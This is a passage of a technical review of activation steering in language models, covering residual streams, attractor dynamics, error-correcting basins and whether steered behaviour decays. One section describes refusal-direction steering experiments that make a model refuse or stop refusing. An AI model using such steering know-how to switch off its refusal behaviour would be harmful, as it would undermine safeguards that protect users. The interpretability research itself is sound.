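# Attractor dynamics in activation space and the decay of steering over long generations

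## What do steering, attractors and decay mean for a language model?

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. It adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as the model runs, which can make the text more flattering or more concerned with weddings, for example. Much of the evidence that this works comes from multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a single letter. It is less clear whether the steered behaviour lasts over an answer of several thousand words or the model drifts back to its usual manner. If it does drift back, one possible explanation is an attractor, a term researchers borrow from physics and neuroscience for a state to which a system returns after a disturbance.

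### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all current language models are decoder-only transformers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, uses OpenAI's early GPT-2-small as a worked example. This model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2-small has 12 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent open model from Meta, has 32.

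Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If x(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, then

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)),

where every layer has its own function f_ℓ. The value of the vector at a given layer and token is the activation there. Because layers only add, whatever enters the stream stays in it until a later layer adds the negative and cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this kind of clearing up. So the architecture does not make an added vector die away, and does not protect it either.

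The two parts of a layer are the multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately, and attention, which moves information from one token to another. In attention, as described in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), the layer computes three vectors from each token's vector, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the products into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Because a token never draws on later tokens, the keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows, and the model can store them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. At each step, only the newest token goes through the layers, and every layer adds one key and one value to the cache.

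The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It divides the scores by a number called the temperature, converts them into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature near zero, the draw almost always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and runs all its layers again on the extended text. This loop is why we can talk about a model's long-run behaviour.

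### Steering vectors

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a steering vector from just two prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second from the first. When they added the difference to the model's activations, it continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

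A single pair is a noisy source, since two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one letter showing the behaviour (sycophancy, for example) and the other its opposite. With N pairs, and a⁺ and a⁻ for the activations at the answer letter, the steering vector is the mean difference

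v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

What varies from question to question tends to cancel, and what separates the two kinds of answer remains. Steering then replaces the activation h at the chosen layer by

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes toward the behaviour and a negative one away from it.

The length of αv relative to the length of h is a better measure of steering strength than α alone. *Steering Awareness* (2025), for instance, leaves its vectors at whatever length the subtraction gives them, so the size of the push depends on the data as well as on α. Relative length matters because layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard length before attention and the perceptron use it. Pakniyat shows that multiplying the whole vector by a positive constant leaves the normalised result unchanged, so only the size of the push relative to the activation can affect the layers that follow. This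 ratio also changes with depth, because activations can grow from layer to layer, as Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found for Llama 3.1 8B in *Transformer Dynamics*. A vector of fixed length is therefore a weaker push near the top of that model's stack than near the bottom.

Most practitioners steer at the middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. But Turner and colleagues found that a wedding-topic vector in GPT-2-XL worked best at layer 6, which is quite early. Wedding words appeared in over 90% of completions there, against about 2% without steering. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, searched layers 10 to 31 in three newer models and found that the best layer depended on the behaviour and the model. Even with the same vector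 and layer, the outcome varies between inputs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that this is partly unavoidable, because a model represents more concepts than it has mutually perpendicular directions, so a push along one concept disturbs others.

For long outputs, which token positions are steered matters more than which layer. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the two classic methods. Turner and colleagues add the vector at one token position, while Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position during generation. The first acts like a brief push and the second like a sustained one, so a fading effect would be unsurprising with the first method but needs explaining with the second.

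Even steering a single token can affect later ones. A vector added at layer 13 changes the keys and values that the layers above compute for that token. These stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. If someone adds the vector for 200 tokens and then stops, the altered keys and values for those tokens remain in the cache, and the steered text remains in the context.

### Attractors, in one well and in two

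A dynamical system is a set of variables and a rule that gives their next values from their current ones. The current values are the system's state. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. An attractor may be a single point, a cycle or something more complicated. Its basin is the set of all starting states that lead to it. Relaxation is the return to the attractor after a disturbance, and its speed can be measured. Hysteresis is dependence on history. For example, a piece of iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed, and demagnetising it takes heat or a field in the opposite direction.

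Two small systems show how much these words commit one to. The first has a single number x as its state, and a push u:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u.

Without a push, x loses a fifth of its value at every step and decays to 0, wherever it started. With a constant push of 1, it rises from 0 through 1, 1.8 and 2.44 and settles at 5, where the push exactly offsets the loss. When the push stops, x falls to 4 and then 3.2, halves in about three steps, and is about 0.54 after ten. It behaves like a ball in a single round valley. A push twice as strong moves the ball twice as far, and the ball always rolls back once the push stops.

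x stays at 5 as long as the push lasts. In a simple attractor model like this, steering has a constant effect while it continues, and the effect decays after it stops. For the effect to fade while steering continues, either the force of the push or the strength of whatever opposes it has to change over time.

The second system has two valleys:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 (x(t) − x(t)³) + u.

Without a push, x can rest at −1 or +1. It can also balance at 0, but any small disturbance there grows. Any start between −3 and 0 leads to −1, and any start between 0 and 3 leads to +1. Close to either resting point, the remaining distance shrinks by a fifth per step, as in the first system.

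Suppose the system starts at −1 and a constant push moves it to the right. The pull back toward −1 is 0.1 (x³ − x), which peaks at about 0.0385 when x = −1/√3, or about −0.58. This peak is the barrier that the push must exceed. With a push of 0.03, x moves to about −0.79, stays there, and returns to −1 when the push is removed. With a push of 0.05, x slowly passes the barrier and settles near 1.19. When that push is removed, x moves to +1 and stays there. Returning it to −1 takes a push of more than 0.0385 in the other direction.

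The outcome depends on how long the push lasts as well as how strong it is. The push of 0.05 needs about 50 steps to carry x past the midpoint. If it stops after 40, x returns to −1, as it would after the weaker push. An experimenter who tried only short pushes would wrongly conclude that there was only one well.

Khona and Fiete describe a good biological example of this second kind. Part of the mouse cortex holds a choice between two actions for about a second before the animal is allowed to act. When experimenters disturbed the activity during this delay, the circuit either corrected the disturbance or jumped to the opposite state, and after a jump the mouse performed the wrong action.

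### Depth, token steps and turns

The t in those formulas stands for time, which can mean at least three things in a language model. It can mean depth, as a token's vector moves from layer to layer within one forward pass. It can mean generation, as the text grows token by token. In a conversation, it can also mean turns, as whole messages follow one another. Pakniyat complains that writers on control theory routinely conflate depth and generation, although the two processes have different states and different rules. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes a vertical path, which follows one token up through the layers, from a horizontal path, which follows the newest token's activation at a fixed layer as the text advances.

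Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that a language model has only between 6 and about 100 layers and that each applies a different map, so a definition of an attractor that relies on long-run behavior has to be replaced by a finite-time version. If each of GPT-2-small's 12 layers removed a fifth of the remaining disturbance, about 7% would be left after the last layer, and whether that counts as a return is a matter of degree. Fernando and Guitchounts use "attractor-like dynamics" to describe movement from layer to layer, and they note that transformers lack the built-in time dynamics of recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into the same units.

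Token steps go on for longer, but the model's state cannot repeat while the context is growing, because the state is the entire context. As Farid says, statements about attractors in generation are statements about a projection of the state, such as the last few tokens or the component of the newest activation along v. An exact return becomes possible once the context window is full and old tokens drop out. There are then finitely many contexts, and Pakniyat shows that a greedy model must end in a cycle. But for GPT-2-small, with its window of 1,024 tokens, the number of possible contexts has more than 4,800 digits, so the theorem is almost no help in understanding a ten-page answer.

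Between turns, text enters the context from outside. Pakniyat models the result of a tool call as a jump in the state, because a block of new text arrives all at once, and a user's message does the same. Khona and Fiete recommend looking for attractors where outside input is as weak and constant as possible, because a changing input can move a system by itself. If a model's persona shifts over thirty replies, for example, the user's messages may have caused the shift. Conversation is therefore a bad place to look for attractors unless the experimenter scripts the user's side.

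A finding in one of these times therefore does not settle anything in another. Even if the upper layers completely remove a disturbance before the top of the stack, it has already altered keys and values that later tokens will use. If the layers shrink it to 1% of its size, the return across depth is nearly perfect, but the remaining 1% can still change the sampled text from "is" to "is not" and alter the course of the text for good. Layers may also amplify a disturbance while the prompt, still in the context, brings the writing back to its subject within a paragraph.

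### What the evidence has to show

The two toy systems predict different experimental results, and these differences are the basis for tests in the rest of the subject. Each result also has at least one ordinary explanation that involves no attractor.

| Test | One well | Two wells | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return after release | Always, at a steady rate | Only after a weak or short push | New tokens no longer receive the vector |
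| Threshold | None; the effect grows in proportion to the push | At a definite strength | One token's score overtakes another's |
| Hysteresis | None | The same push gives different states, depending on history | The runs have different words in their context |
| Convergence from different starts | All runs reach one state | Runs reach one of two, depending on the side they start from | A shared prompt drives every run to the same place |

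Return after release is the weakest of the four tests. A system with no memory passes it at once, because its behaviour depends only on the present input, which is back to normal. A gradual return at a similar rate across prompts would be stronger evidence. Recovery across layers calls for even more caution. Khona and Fiete warn that a plain feedforward network, in which signals pass through once and never return, can erase disturbances quickly without any attractor, and a transformer's forward pass is a feedforward network. For them, the decisive sign is that the same states persist over time and across conditions, including after the input that produced them is gone.

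A threshold in steering strength α suggests a second attractor only if it appears in the activations or in behaviour averaged over many random samples. With greedy decoding, the answer to a multiple-choice question flips from A to B at some exact value of α even if the underlying activation changes smoothly and in proportion to α.

Hysteresis would be the most informative result, but it needs the most careful control. To test for it, one can compare two runs that now receive the same push, one of which received a much stronger push earlier. If they behave differently, the earlier push may have had a lasting effect on the activations, but it also changed the text that run wrote, and the text alone could explain the difference. To separate the two, one can give an unsteered model the finished text and have it recompute all activations. Any difference that remains was carried by the text, and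 the rest was in the cache. Hundia and colleagues already run this kind of unsteered pass over steered answers, though to test whether the recomputed activations reveal that the steering had worked. They often did on multiple-choice questions, but the signal was unreliable on open-ended answers.

"Decay" is used loosely for several outcomes. In fading, the steered behaviour weakens while the prose remains fluent. In collapse, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent, or breaks off. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones visibly degraded the writing. Hundia and colleagues found that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which an automatic judge may score as the target behaviour because nonsense is hard to tell from hallucination. They discarded every combination of layer and strength unless more than 28 of 32 answers passed a fluency check. Carry-over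 through text, by contrast, makes a behaviour look durable after steering has ended. A model may also drop the steered subject and return to the original question while the vector is still being added at every token.

An average over runs can hide these differences. If half the runs keep the behaviour in full and the other half turn to gibberish that the judge scores as zero, the mean falls by half, and its graph looks the same as if the behaviour had faded steadily in every run.

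## Do a model's layers pull a disturbed activation back?

Suppose someone adds a vector to one token's activation at layer 5 of a 32-layer model. More than 25 layers then work on the disturbed activation before the model picks a token. To see what they do to it, one can compare this run with an undisturbed run on the same text. Let δ(ℓ) be the difference between the two activations after layer ℓ. Since every layer adds its output to the stream,

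δ(ℓ+1) = δ(ℓ) + [f_ℓ(x(ℓ) + δ(ℓ)) − f_ℓ(x(ℓ))].

If a layer writes the same output in both runs, the bracket is zero and the difference passes through unchanged. The difference shrinks only if the layer writes something that partly cancels it, which would be a true return.

Dilution can look much like correction. Suppose the added vector has length 2 and the activation grows from length 10 to length 100 as it passes through the layers. The disturbance falls from 20% of the activation to 2%, although no layer has corrected anything. Since the later layers respond to relative size, the model may behave almost as if it had recovered. The disturbance may also remain at full strength in directions that the remaining layers hardly use, so the output barely changes. Similarly, in what interpretability researchers call self-repair, later components make up for one that an experimenter has switched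 off. This restores the output, but the activations need not return to what they were.

### One map or thirty-two?

If we treat depth as time, adding f(x) to x is the simplest numerical way to follow dx/dt = f(x) for one unit of time, so a stack of layers resembles a crude simulation of a flow. The analogy's weak point, as Farid noted, is that f changes at every layer. Layer 11 may move a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged, and then the layers have no common resting point for the activation to return to.

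In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) tested how well a single matrix can describe all of a model's layers. They ran 100 exam questions in each of 57 subjects through Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, and for each subject fitted the matrix that best predicts every layer's output from its input. On average, the prediction missed by about 18% of the activation's length. For five subjects, they also tested the prediction that the next layer changes nothing. That missed by 24.5%, compared with 19% for the matrix, so much of the matrix's accuracy comes from how little each layer changes the activation. The matrix explains about 99% of the variance between layers 3 and 33 but is useless at the first layer.

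The middle layers are thus similar enough that it makes some sense to speak of a common rule, but this does not show that the rule shrinks disturbances. Kayal and Dashti fitted the matrix to undisturbed runs and restricted it to 100 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it does not describe a disturbance that points outside them. Farid measured stretching directly in Pythia, a family of open research models, and found that training makes each layer stretch disturbances more, which counts against the idea that layers pull a disturbed activation back. But the directions that consecutive layers stretch also become less aligned during training, so the stretching does not simply multiply from layer to layer. A layer can also stretch some directions while it shrinks others.

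Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, go further and model the layers as one contracting map applied again and again. They start from the observation that Llama 3.1 8B gives similar activations at layer 24 to prompts about the same fictional world. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" lands close to a question about Mount Doom and away from questions about Harry Potter. For each concept they approximate the path from layer 0 to layer 24 by k applications of

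V → MV + t,

where the matrix M has to shrink all distances. Like the one-well system with its factor of 0.8, such a map has a single resting point, and every start converges to it.

This fit cannot show that the layers contract, because Chytas and Singh built contraction into it. It is also extremely flexible, since with 4,096 dimensions M has nearly 17 million entries, and determining them would take more than 4,000 prompts per concept. Chytas and Singh also use whichever layer separates the concepts best, which is 24 for fictional worlds, 19 for programming languages and 27 for natural languages. If the activations for the Gandalf and Mount Doom prompts move apart again in later layers, as they presumably must for the model to answer the prompts differently, then they don't settle where they are at layer 24.

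In the experiments, the "attractor" is the average activation of a concept's prompts at the chosen layer, so it closely resembles a steering vector. Chytas and Singh use it to block questions about particular authors and to switch programming languages. But one of their tests shows that activations need not settle at this average. They injected the average for an operation such as "subtract 2" into a prompt that contained only a number. With three-digit numbers, the model got 19% right using the average over all demonstrations and 43% using the average over only three-digit demonstrations. They conclude that plain averaging may produce a point that doesn't correspond to any well-defined attractor.

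### Tokens that cluster

A mathematical literature does prove convergence across depth, though for a much simplified transformer. It began with *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), and the fullest account is by Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*. They treat each token as a particle on a sphere, since layer normalisation fixes the length of its vector, and let depth run continuously. Each token x_i then moves according to

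dx_i/dt = P( Σ_j a_ij x_j ), with a_ij = exp(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) / Σ_k exp(β⟨x_i, x_k⟩).

The attention weight a_ij is larger the closer token j is to token i, and β sets how sharply the weight falls with distance. P removes the part of the sum that would push token i off the sphere. So every token moves toward a weighted average of all tokens.

In three or more dimensions, the tokens eventually gather at a single point for any β. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, they do so exponentially fast. The tokens first form a few clusters quickly, and these clusters then merge in pairs much more slowly. Geshkovski and colleagues think real models work in this long intermediate stage, because a full collapse would leave only one possible next token.

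The theorem relies on many simplifications. Queries, keys and values all equal the token's own vector, every layer is the same, there is one attention head, tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and there are no perceptron layers. Geshkovski and colleagues checked the result on a trained network, ALBERT XLarge v2, which reuses the same weights at every layer. They ran a random Wikipedia paragraph through it and found that by layer 24 the similarities between tokens were concentrated near the maximum. Running the shared layer 48 times strengthened the effect. This is a fair test of the model they analysed, but most language models do not share weights across layers.

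Clustering also differs from the return we are looking for, because the theorem concerns different tokens in one run, whereas a disturbance experiment compares the same token in two runs. The equation depends only on the angles between tokens, so if we rotate all the tokens by the same amount at the start, they stay rotated by that amount relative to the undisturbed run. If we disturb only one token among hundreds, the others pull it toward them. Steering that adds the same vector at every position is closer to rotating all the tokens, so even this idealised model gives no general reason to expect steering to wear off with depth.

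Convergence to a single cluster depends on the model's assumptions. Two 2026 papers replace the identical layers with random ones, as in a network before training. Fedorov (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, makes the value matrices random and shows that two tokens can then settle at opposite points of the sphere. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, draw new attention weights for every layer and head, and identify conditions that weaken clustering. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds a large family of clustered resting states even without randomness, in a minimal attention model with many tokens and dimensions. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, shows that the speed of convergence changes with the normalisation scheme.

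*Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) contains the result that bears most directly on disturbances. Its model includes the perceptron layers, with random weights that differ from layer to layer. Every token passes through the same random layers, and this shared noise can pull the tokens together. The paper proves that tokens converge exponentially on average if the noise is strong enough relative to any effect of attention that keeps them apart. In a simulation without attention, 64 tokens in four dimensions still gathered into tight clusters over 2,000 layers. One common choice of perceptron function, tanh without bias terms, produced two opposite clusters instead of one.

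With attention off, a token and its disturbed copy are two tokens going through the same layers. If all tokens converge, the disturbed copy does return to the original. But the same process brings "cat" and "dog" together, so a stack of layers that corrected every disturbance would also erase its input. This is perhaps why Farid's result for trained layers is the opposite. Any correction in a working model therefore has to be selective, removing some differences and keeping others.

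### Teleporting an activation

Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether a trained model's layers pull a disturbed activation back. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the activations vary most across passages and layers. In the plane of these two directions, the activations follow a curved path from layer to layer. They then ran the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and, at a chosen layer, "teleported" the activation by replacing it with a point from a grid in the plane, typically ten by ten. Arrows on their plots show where the activation went over the next six layers.

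Paths teleported at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back toward the undisturbed path. Those teleported at layer 0 scattered and often ended far away, and those teleported at layer 31 scattered even more. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the recovery as "akin to a pseudo-attractor". In their abstract they place it in the lower layers, but in the experiment it was strongest in the middle ones. The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence against recovery, because that is the model's last layer and almost no computation remains in which the path could recover.

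Dilution alone would not bring the paths back toward their original positions, because an offset that no layer cancels keeps its absolute size. Something in the middle layers seems to counteract the displacement, at least within the plane. But teleporting also sets the other 4,094 dimensions to their average values, which erases most of the activation's information about the sentence. The plots cannot show whether any of that information returns, since two activations at the same point in the plane can lead to quite different next tokens.

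Teleporting is also a much cruder disturbance than steering, which leaves the rest of the activation in place. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that it may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from other inputs.

### Plateaus around real activations

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) had already done something close to such a swap in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took two prompts and recorded the last token's activation after the first layer in each (A and B). They then moved from A to B in 50 small steps along a straight line. At each step, they ran the first prompt with the intermediate activation in place of A and measured how far the final layer's activation had moved.

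One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The final activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then hardly changed again until it reached B. For prompts with nearly the same meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that activation space divides into stable regions with sharp borders, and that similar prompts share a region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jump became sharper with model size and with training, except in the Gemma models.

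Untrained models also have normalisation layers but gave nearly straight lines, so normalisation alone cannot produce the flat stretches. Another possible cause is attention to the earlier, undisturbed tokens, which brings in information from the first prompt at every layer. This might hold the final activation near A, but it does not explain why the curve is also flat near B.

Flat stretches in the curve don't show that the layers pull a disturbed activation back. Janiak and colleagues plot its final distance from A as a share of the final distance between A and B, which may have grown through the layers. Suppose A and B are 10 units apart after the first layer and 100 units apart at the end. A fifth of the way along the line from A to B, the disturbance is 2 units. If the final activation has moved only 5% of the way to B, the curve looks flat, but the disturbance has grown to 5 units.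 Stable regions can therefore exist even if the layers increase small disturbances. They show that layers amplify a small step away from a real activation much less than a crossing from one region to the next.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) compared disturbances starting from real and artificial activations. Some artificial activations were random draws with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and others combined directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a few interpretable parts. Over 1,000 disturbances of each kind in GPT-2-small, the plateaus were flattest around the real activations. If the flatness came from the general shape of the space, the plateaus should have been just as flat around the artificial ones. Training seems to have made the model less sensitive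 to disturbances where activations normally fall.

In the same experiments, the width of this protection depended on the direction of the push. When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed a real activation toward another real one, the final layer's response rose most steeply after about 41 steps of 0.5 units each. When they pushed toward a random point, the steepest rise came after about 52 steps. A typical activation at that layer has a length of about 56, so these pushes were roughly 37% and 47% of the activation's length.

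### Features get through

There is a theoretical reason to expect this dependence on direction. The directions that represent a model's many concepts cannot all be perpendicular, so each active concept produces faint false signals for many others. To compute reliably, the layers would have to suppress these false signals and let real ones pass. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

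They disturbed the activation at layer 2 by rotating it toward a chosen direction. Rotation keeps the activation's length fixed, so no effect can come from layer normalisation rescaling a longer vector. They measured the distance from the undisturbed run at the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which this distance passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

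The main test compares pure directions with mixtures. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two parts of a mixed push, each divided by the push that breaks the plateau in that direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the mixtures that just break the plateau with the curve

s₁^p + s₂^p = 1.

If p is 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction, so neither is special. If p is larger, the mixture needs a larger perturbation to break it, as expected if the layers treat the mixture as noise.

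Directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", gave a mean p of 2.42 and a median of 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B. Directions from a sparse autoencoder gave a mean of 2.28, and random directions gave 2.03. Differences between randomly paired activations gave 2.05. They are the most demanding comparison because they share the statistics of real activations and lack only a common concept. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrast directions toward random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. They repeated the contrast measurement in five other models and at other layers and thresholds, and the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

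The pattern is consistent but the effect is small. Under the formula, an even mixture of two directions needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure one. That is about 5% larger for p = 2.3, compared with 41% larger if the thresholds were completely independent. The true effect may be stronger than the measured one, because the contrast directions only approximate whatever directions the model uses. In a small network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found exponents between 3 and 3.4, which fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones.

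Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest two possible explanations for the plateaus. The plateaus could reflect general robustness acquired in training, with broad basins of attraction similar to the error-correcting basins of Finlayson and colleagues. Or the layers may map any activation outside the usual range back into it, whatever its direction. The two researchers also note that plateaus become more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement. Gradual correction would produce that pattern, but so would layers that amplify large differences and leave small ones alone. Measuring the size of the disturbance at each layer, in all dimensions, would distinguish gradual correction from this selective amplification.

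For steering, the direction of a disturbance matters more than the mechanism behind the layers' response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built their contrast directions the same way Panickssery and colleagues built their steering vectors, and later layers are especially sensitive to these directions. If the layers correct errors, they should remove random noise much more thoroughly than a well-made steering vector. Rotating the activation 30 degrees toward poverty at layer 2 made Gemma-2-9B continue "The other day I met someone who" with a man too poor to buy food, even though the activation still had to pass through about forty layers.

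## Does steering move activations into a different basin?

The push toward poverty still affected the model's output about forty layers later. The layers may have passed the displacement along, or the push may have moved the activation into a region that the model normally uses for other inputs, where the layers then kept it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They propose that a model's layers move activations toward regions that produce coherent text, and that steering moves an activation from one such region to another. If so, the same layers that undo a small push would, after a large enough push, move the activation further into the new region.

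### A circle through an activation

To map these regions, Finlayson and colleagues take an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length one, and draw a circle around the origin that passes through x:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length one. Every point on the circle is as long as x and differs from it only in direction. They pass each point through a block of several layers, f, which gives a closed curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). The speed ‖dη/dθ‖ is how fast the output moves as the input goes around the circle. Where the speed is low, the layers keep neighbouring points relatively close together, and where it is high, they stretch them apart. A basin in this sense is the region around a minimum of speed, and a barrier is a peak between two minima.

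The researchers compared natural activations from web pages and other documents with two kinds of synthetic activation in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They made one kind by drawing random activations with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, and the other by shuffling each coordinate among the natural activations. Along a circle through two natural activations, the speed is low near each of them and peaks in between. Two synthetic activations generally share one basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996. AUROC here is the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The difference appears only over several layers. Over a single layer, the speed profiles of natural and synthetic activations look much the same.

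Giglemiani and colleagues had already found that plateaus are flattest around real activations. The new result is that different real activations have separate plateaus. But the speeds are relative, so small disturbances may still grow inside a basin, as they may on a plateau. A low relative speed is therefore not enough to show that the basins are "attracting", as Finlayson and colleagues call them.

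The measurements of activation length are better evidence of correction. Natural activations usually grow from layer to layer, but synthetic ones shrink at many layers. To shrink an activation, a layer has to write something that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions. After a few more layers, the synthetic activations begin to grow at nearly the natural rate, so the layers seem to have moved them into the normal range, though not necessarily to any particular natural activation.

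Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, use a stricter definition of an attractor. They look for directions that a simplified layer would leave unchanged, and call one an attractor only if all small deviations from it shrink. If some shrink and others grow, it is a saddle. They find that attention often draws activations together and that the perceptron layers often spread them out again, mostly through saddles and rotation rather than by creating many attractors. A circle tests only one direction of deviation at a time, so a saddle could be mistaken for a basin.

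### Refusal and Chinese

Finlayson and colleagues first tested steering on refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their vector is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. They mapped the space along this vector for each token of the model's answer to "Why is the sky blue?" Many tokens had two basins, a deep one where the activation was and a shallow one on the refusal side. When the model refused to answer "How do I poison someone?", the activations were on the refusal side. They then asked about the sky again and moved only the activation of the first response token into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of the later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin too.

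These later tokens are part of a refusal, and the tokens of an ordinary refusal lie in the same basin without any steering. The words already written, together with the first token's altered keys and values, could put them there, so their position doesn't show that the basin held them. The experiment is good evidence that a push across the barrier can start a refusal, but the maps cover only one benign and one harmful request, and the push was stronger than usual.

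In a second, larger test, Finlayson and colleagues subtracted the average layer-16 activation of English Wikipedia text from that of Chinese Wikipedia text, and added the difference to English activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They again found two basins along this direction, one where activations led to English next tokens and one where they led to Chinese ones. If steering works by moving activations between basins, a fixed strength should fail when it undershoots or overshoots the second basin. They therefore chose the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the point of lowest speed in the steered direction.

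On 10,000 tokens of web text from outside Wikipedia, the basin method gave a Chinese next token 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a fixed steering strength tuned on Wikipedia. An oracle that chose the best strength for each token by looking at the output reached 82.4%, so the basin method closed about two-fifths of the gap between the fixed strength and the oracle. On Wikipedia text, the basin method reached 69.1%, the fixed strength 68.1% and the oracle 79.1%, so the method closed only about a tenth of the gap.

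The gain is statistically significant and the method ordinarily has no strength to tune, which counts in favour of the basins. However, the comparison includes no other rule that adapts the strength to each token, so some of the gain may come from the adaptation itself rather than from the basins. The test also covers only the next token, so it cannot show whether the model would continue writing in Chinese.

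In some experiments, including the one that matched basins with output languages, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except a marker at the start of the text. They wanted to isolate the perceptron layers, which seem to be the main source of error correction. But removing the context also removes the earlier tokens, from which attention could restore the original language or task. They call the work "largely exploratory".

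### What happens to the push on the way up

In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the steered and unsteered runs moved apart with depth, whereas they would have converged if later layers pulled the steered activation back to where it came from. Steering turned the last token's activation by about 12 degrees at the steered layer, and the angle grew to over 40 degrees by the final layer. Dilution by growing activations cannot explain this, because it would make the angle smaller. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares two disturbances of equal size, one that turns the activation and one that changes only its length. By the final layer, the first had grown about 25-fold and the second, which layer normalisation partly absorbs, about 8-fold.

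This growth is consistent with the basin account. Layers stretch the space at the barriers between basins, so an activation that crosses a barrier should end up far from where it would otherwise have been. But the growth is evidence against the simpler idea that layers remove a steering vector as if it were an error.

Steering can work without changing which tokens the model attends to. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three models while keeping all attention weights the same as without steering. Steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. The steering vector worked mainly through the perceptron layers and the attention value vectors, and much less through the queries and keys.

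The shift caused by a steering vector changes direction as it passes through later layers. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematics, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, vectors at many different layers gave similar gains. To test whether an early vector turns into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the model, they measured the shift that each vector caused at every later layer.

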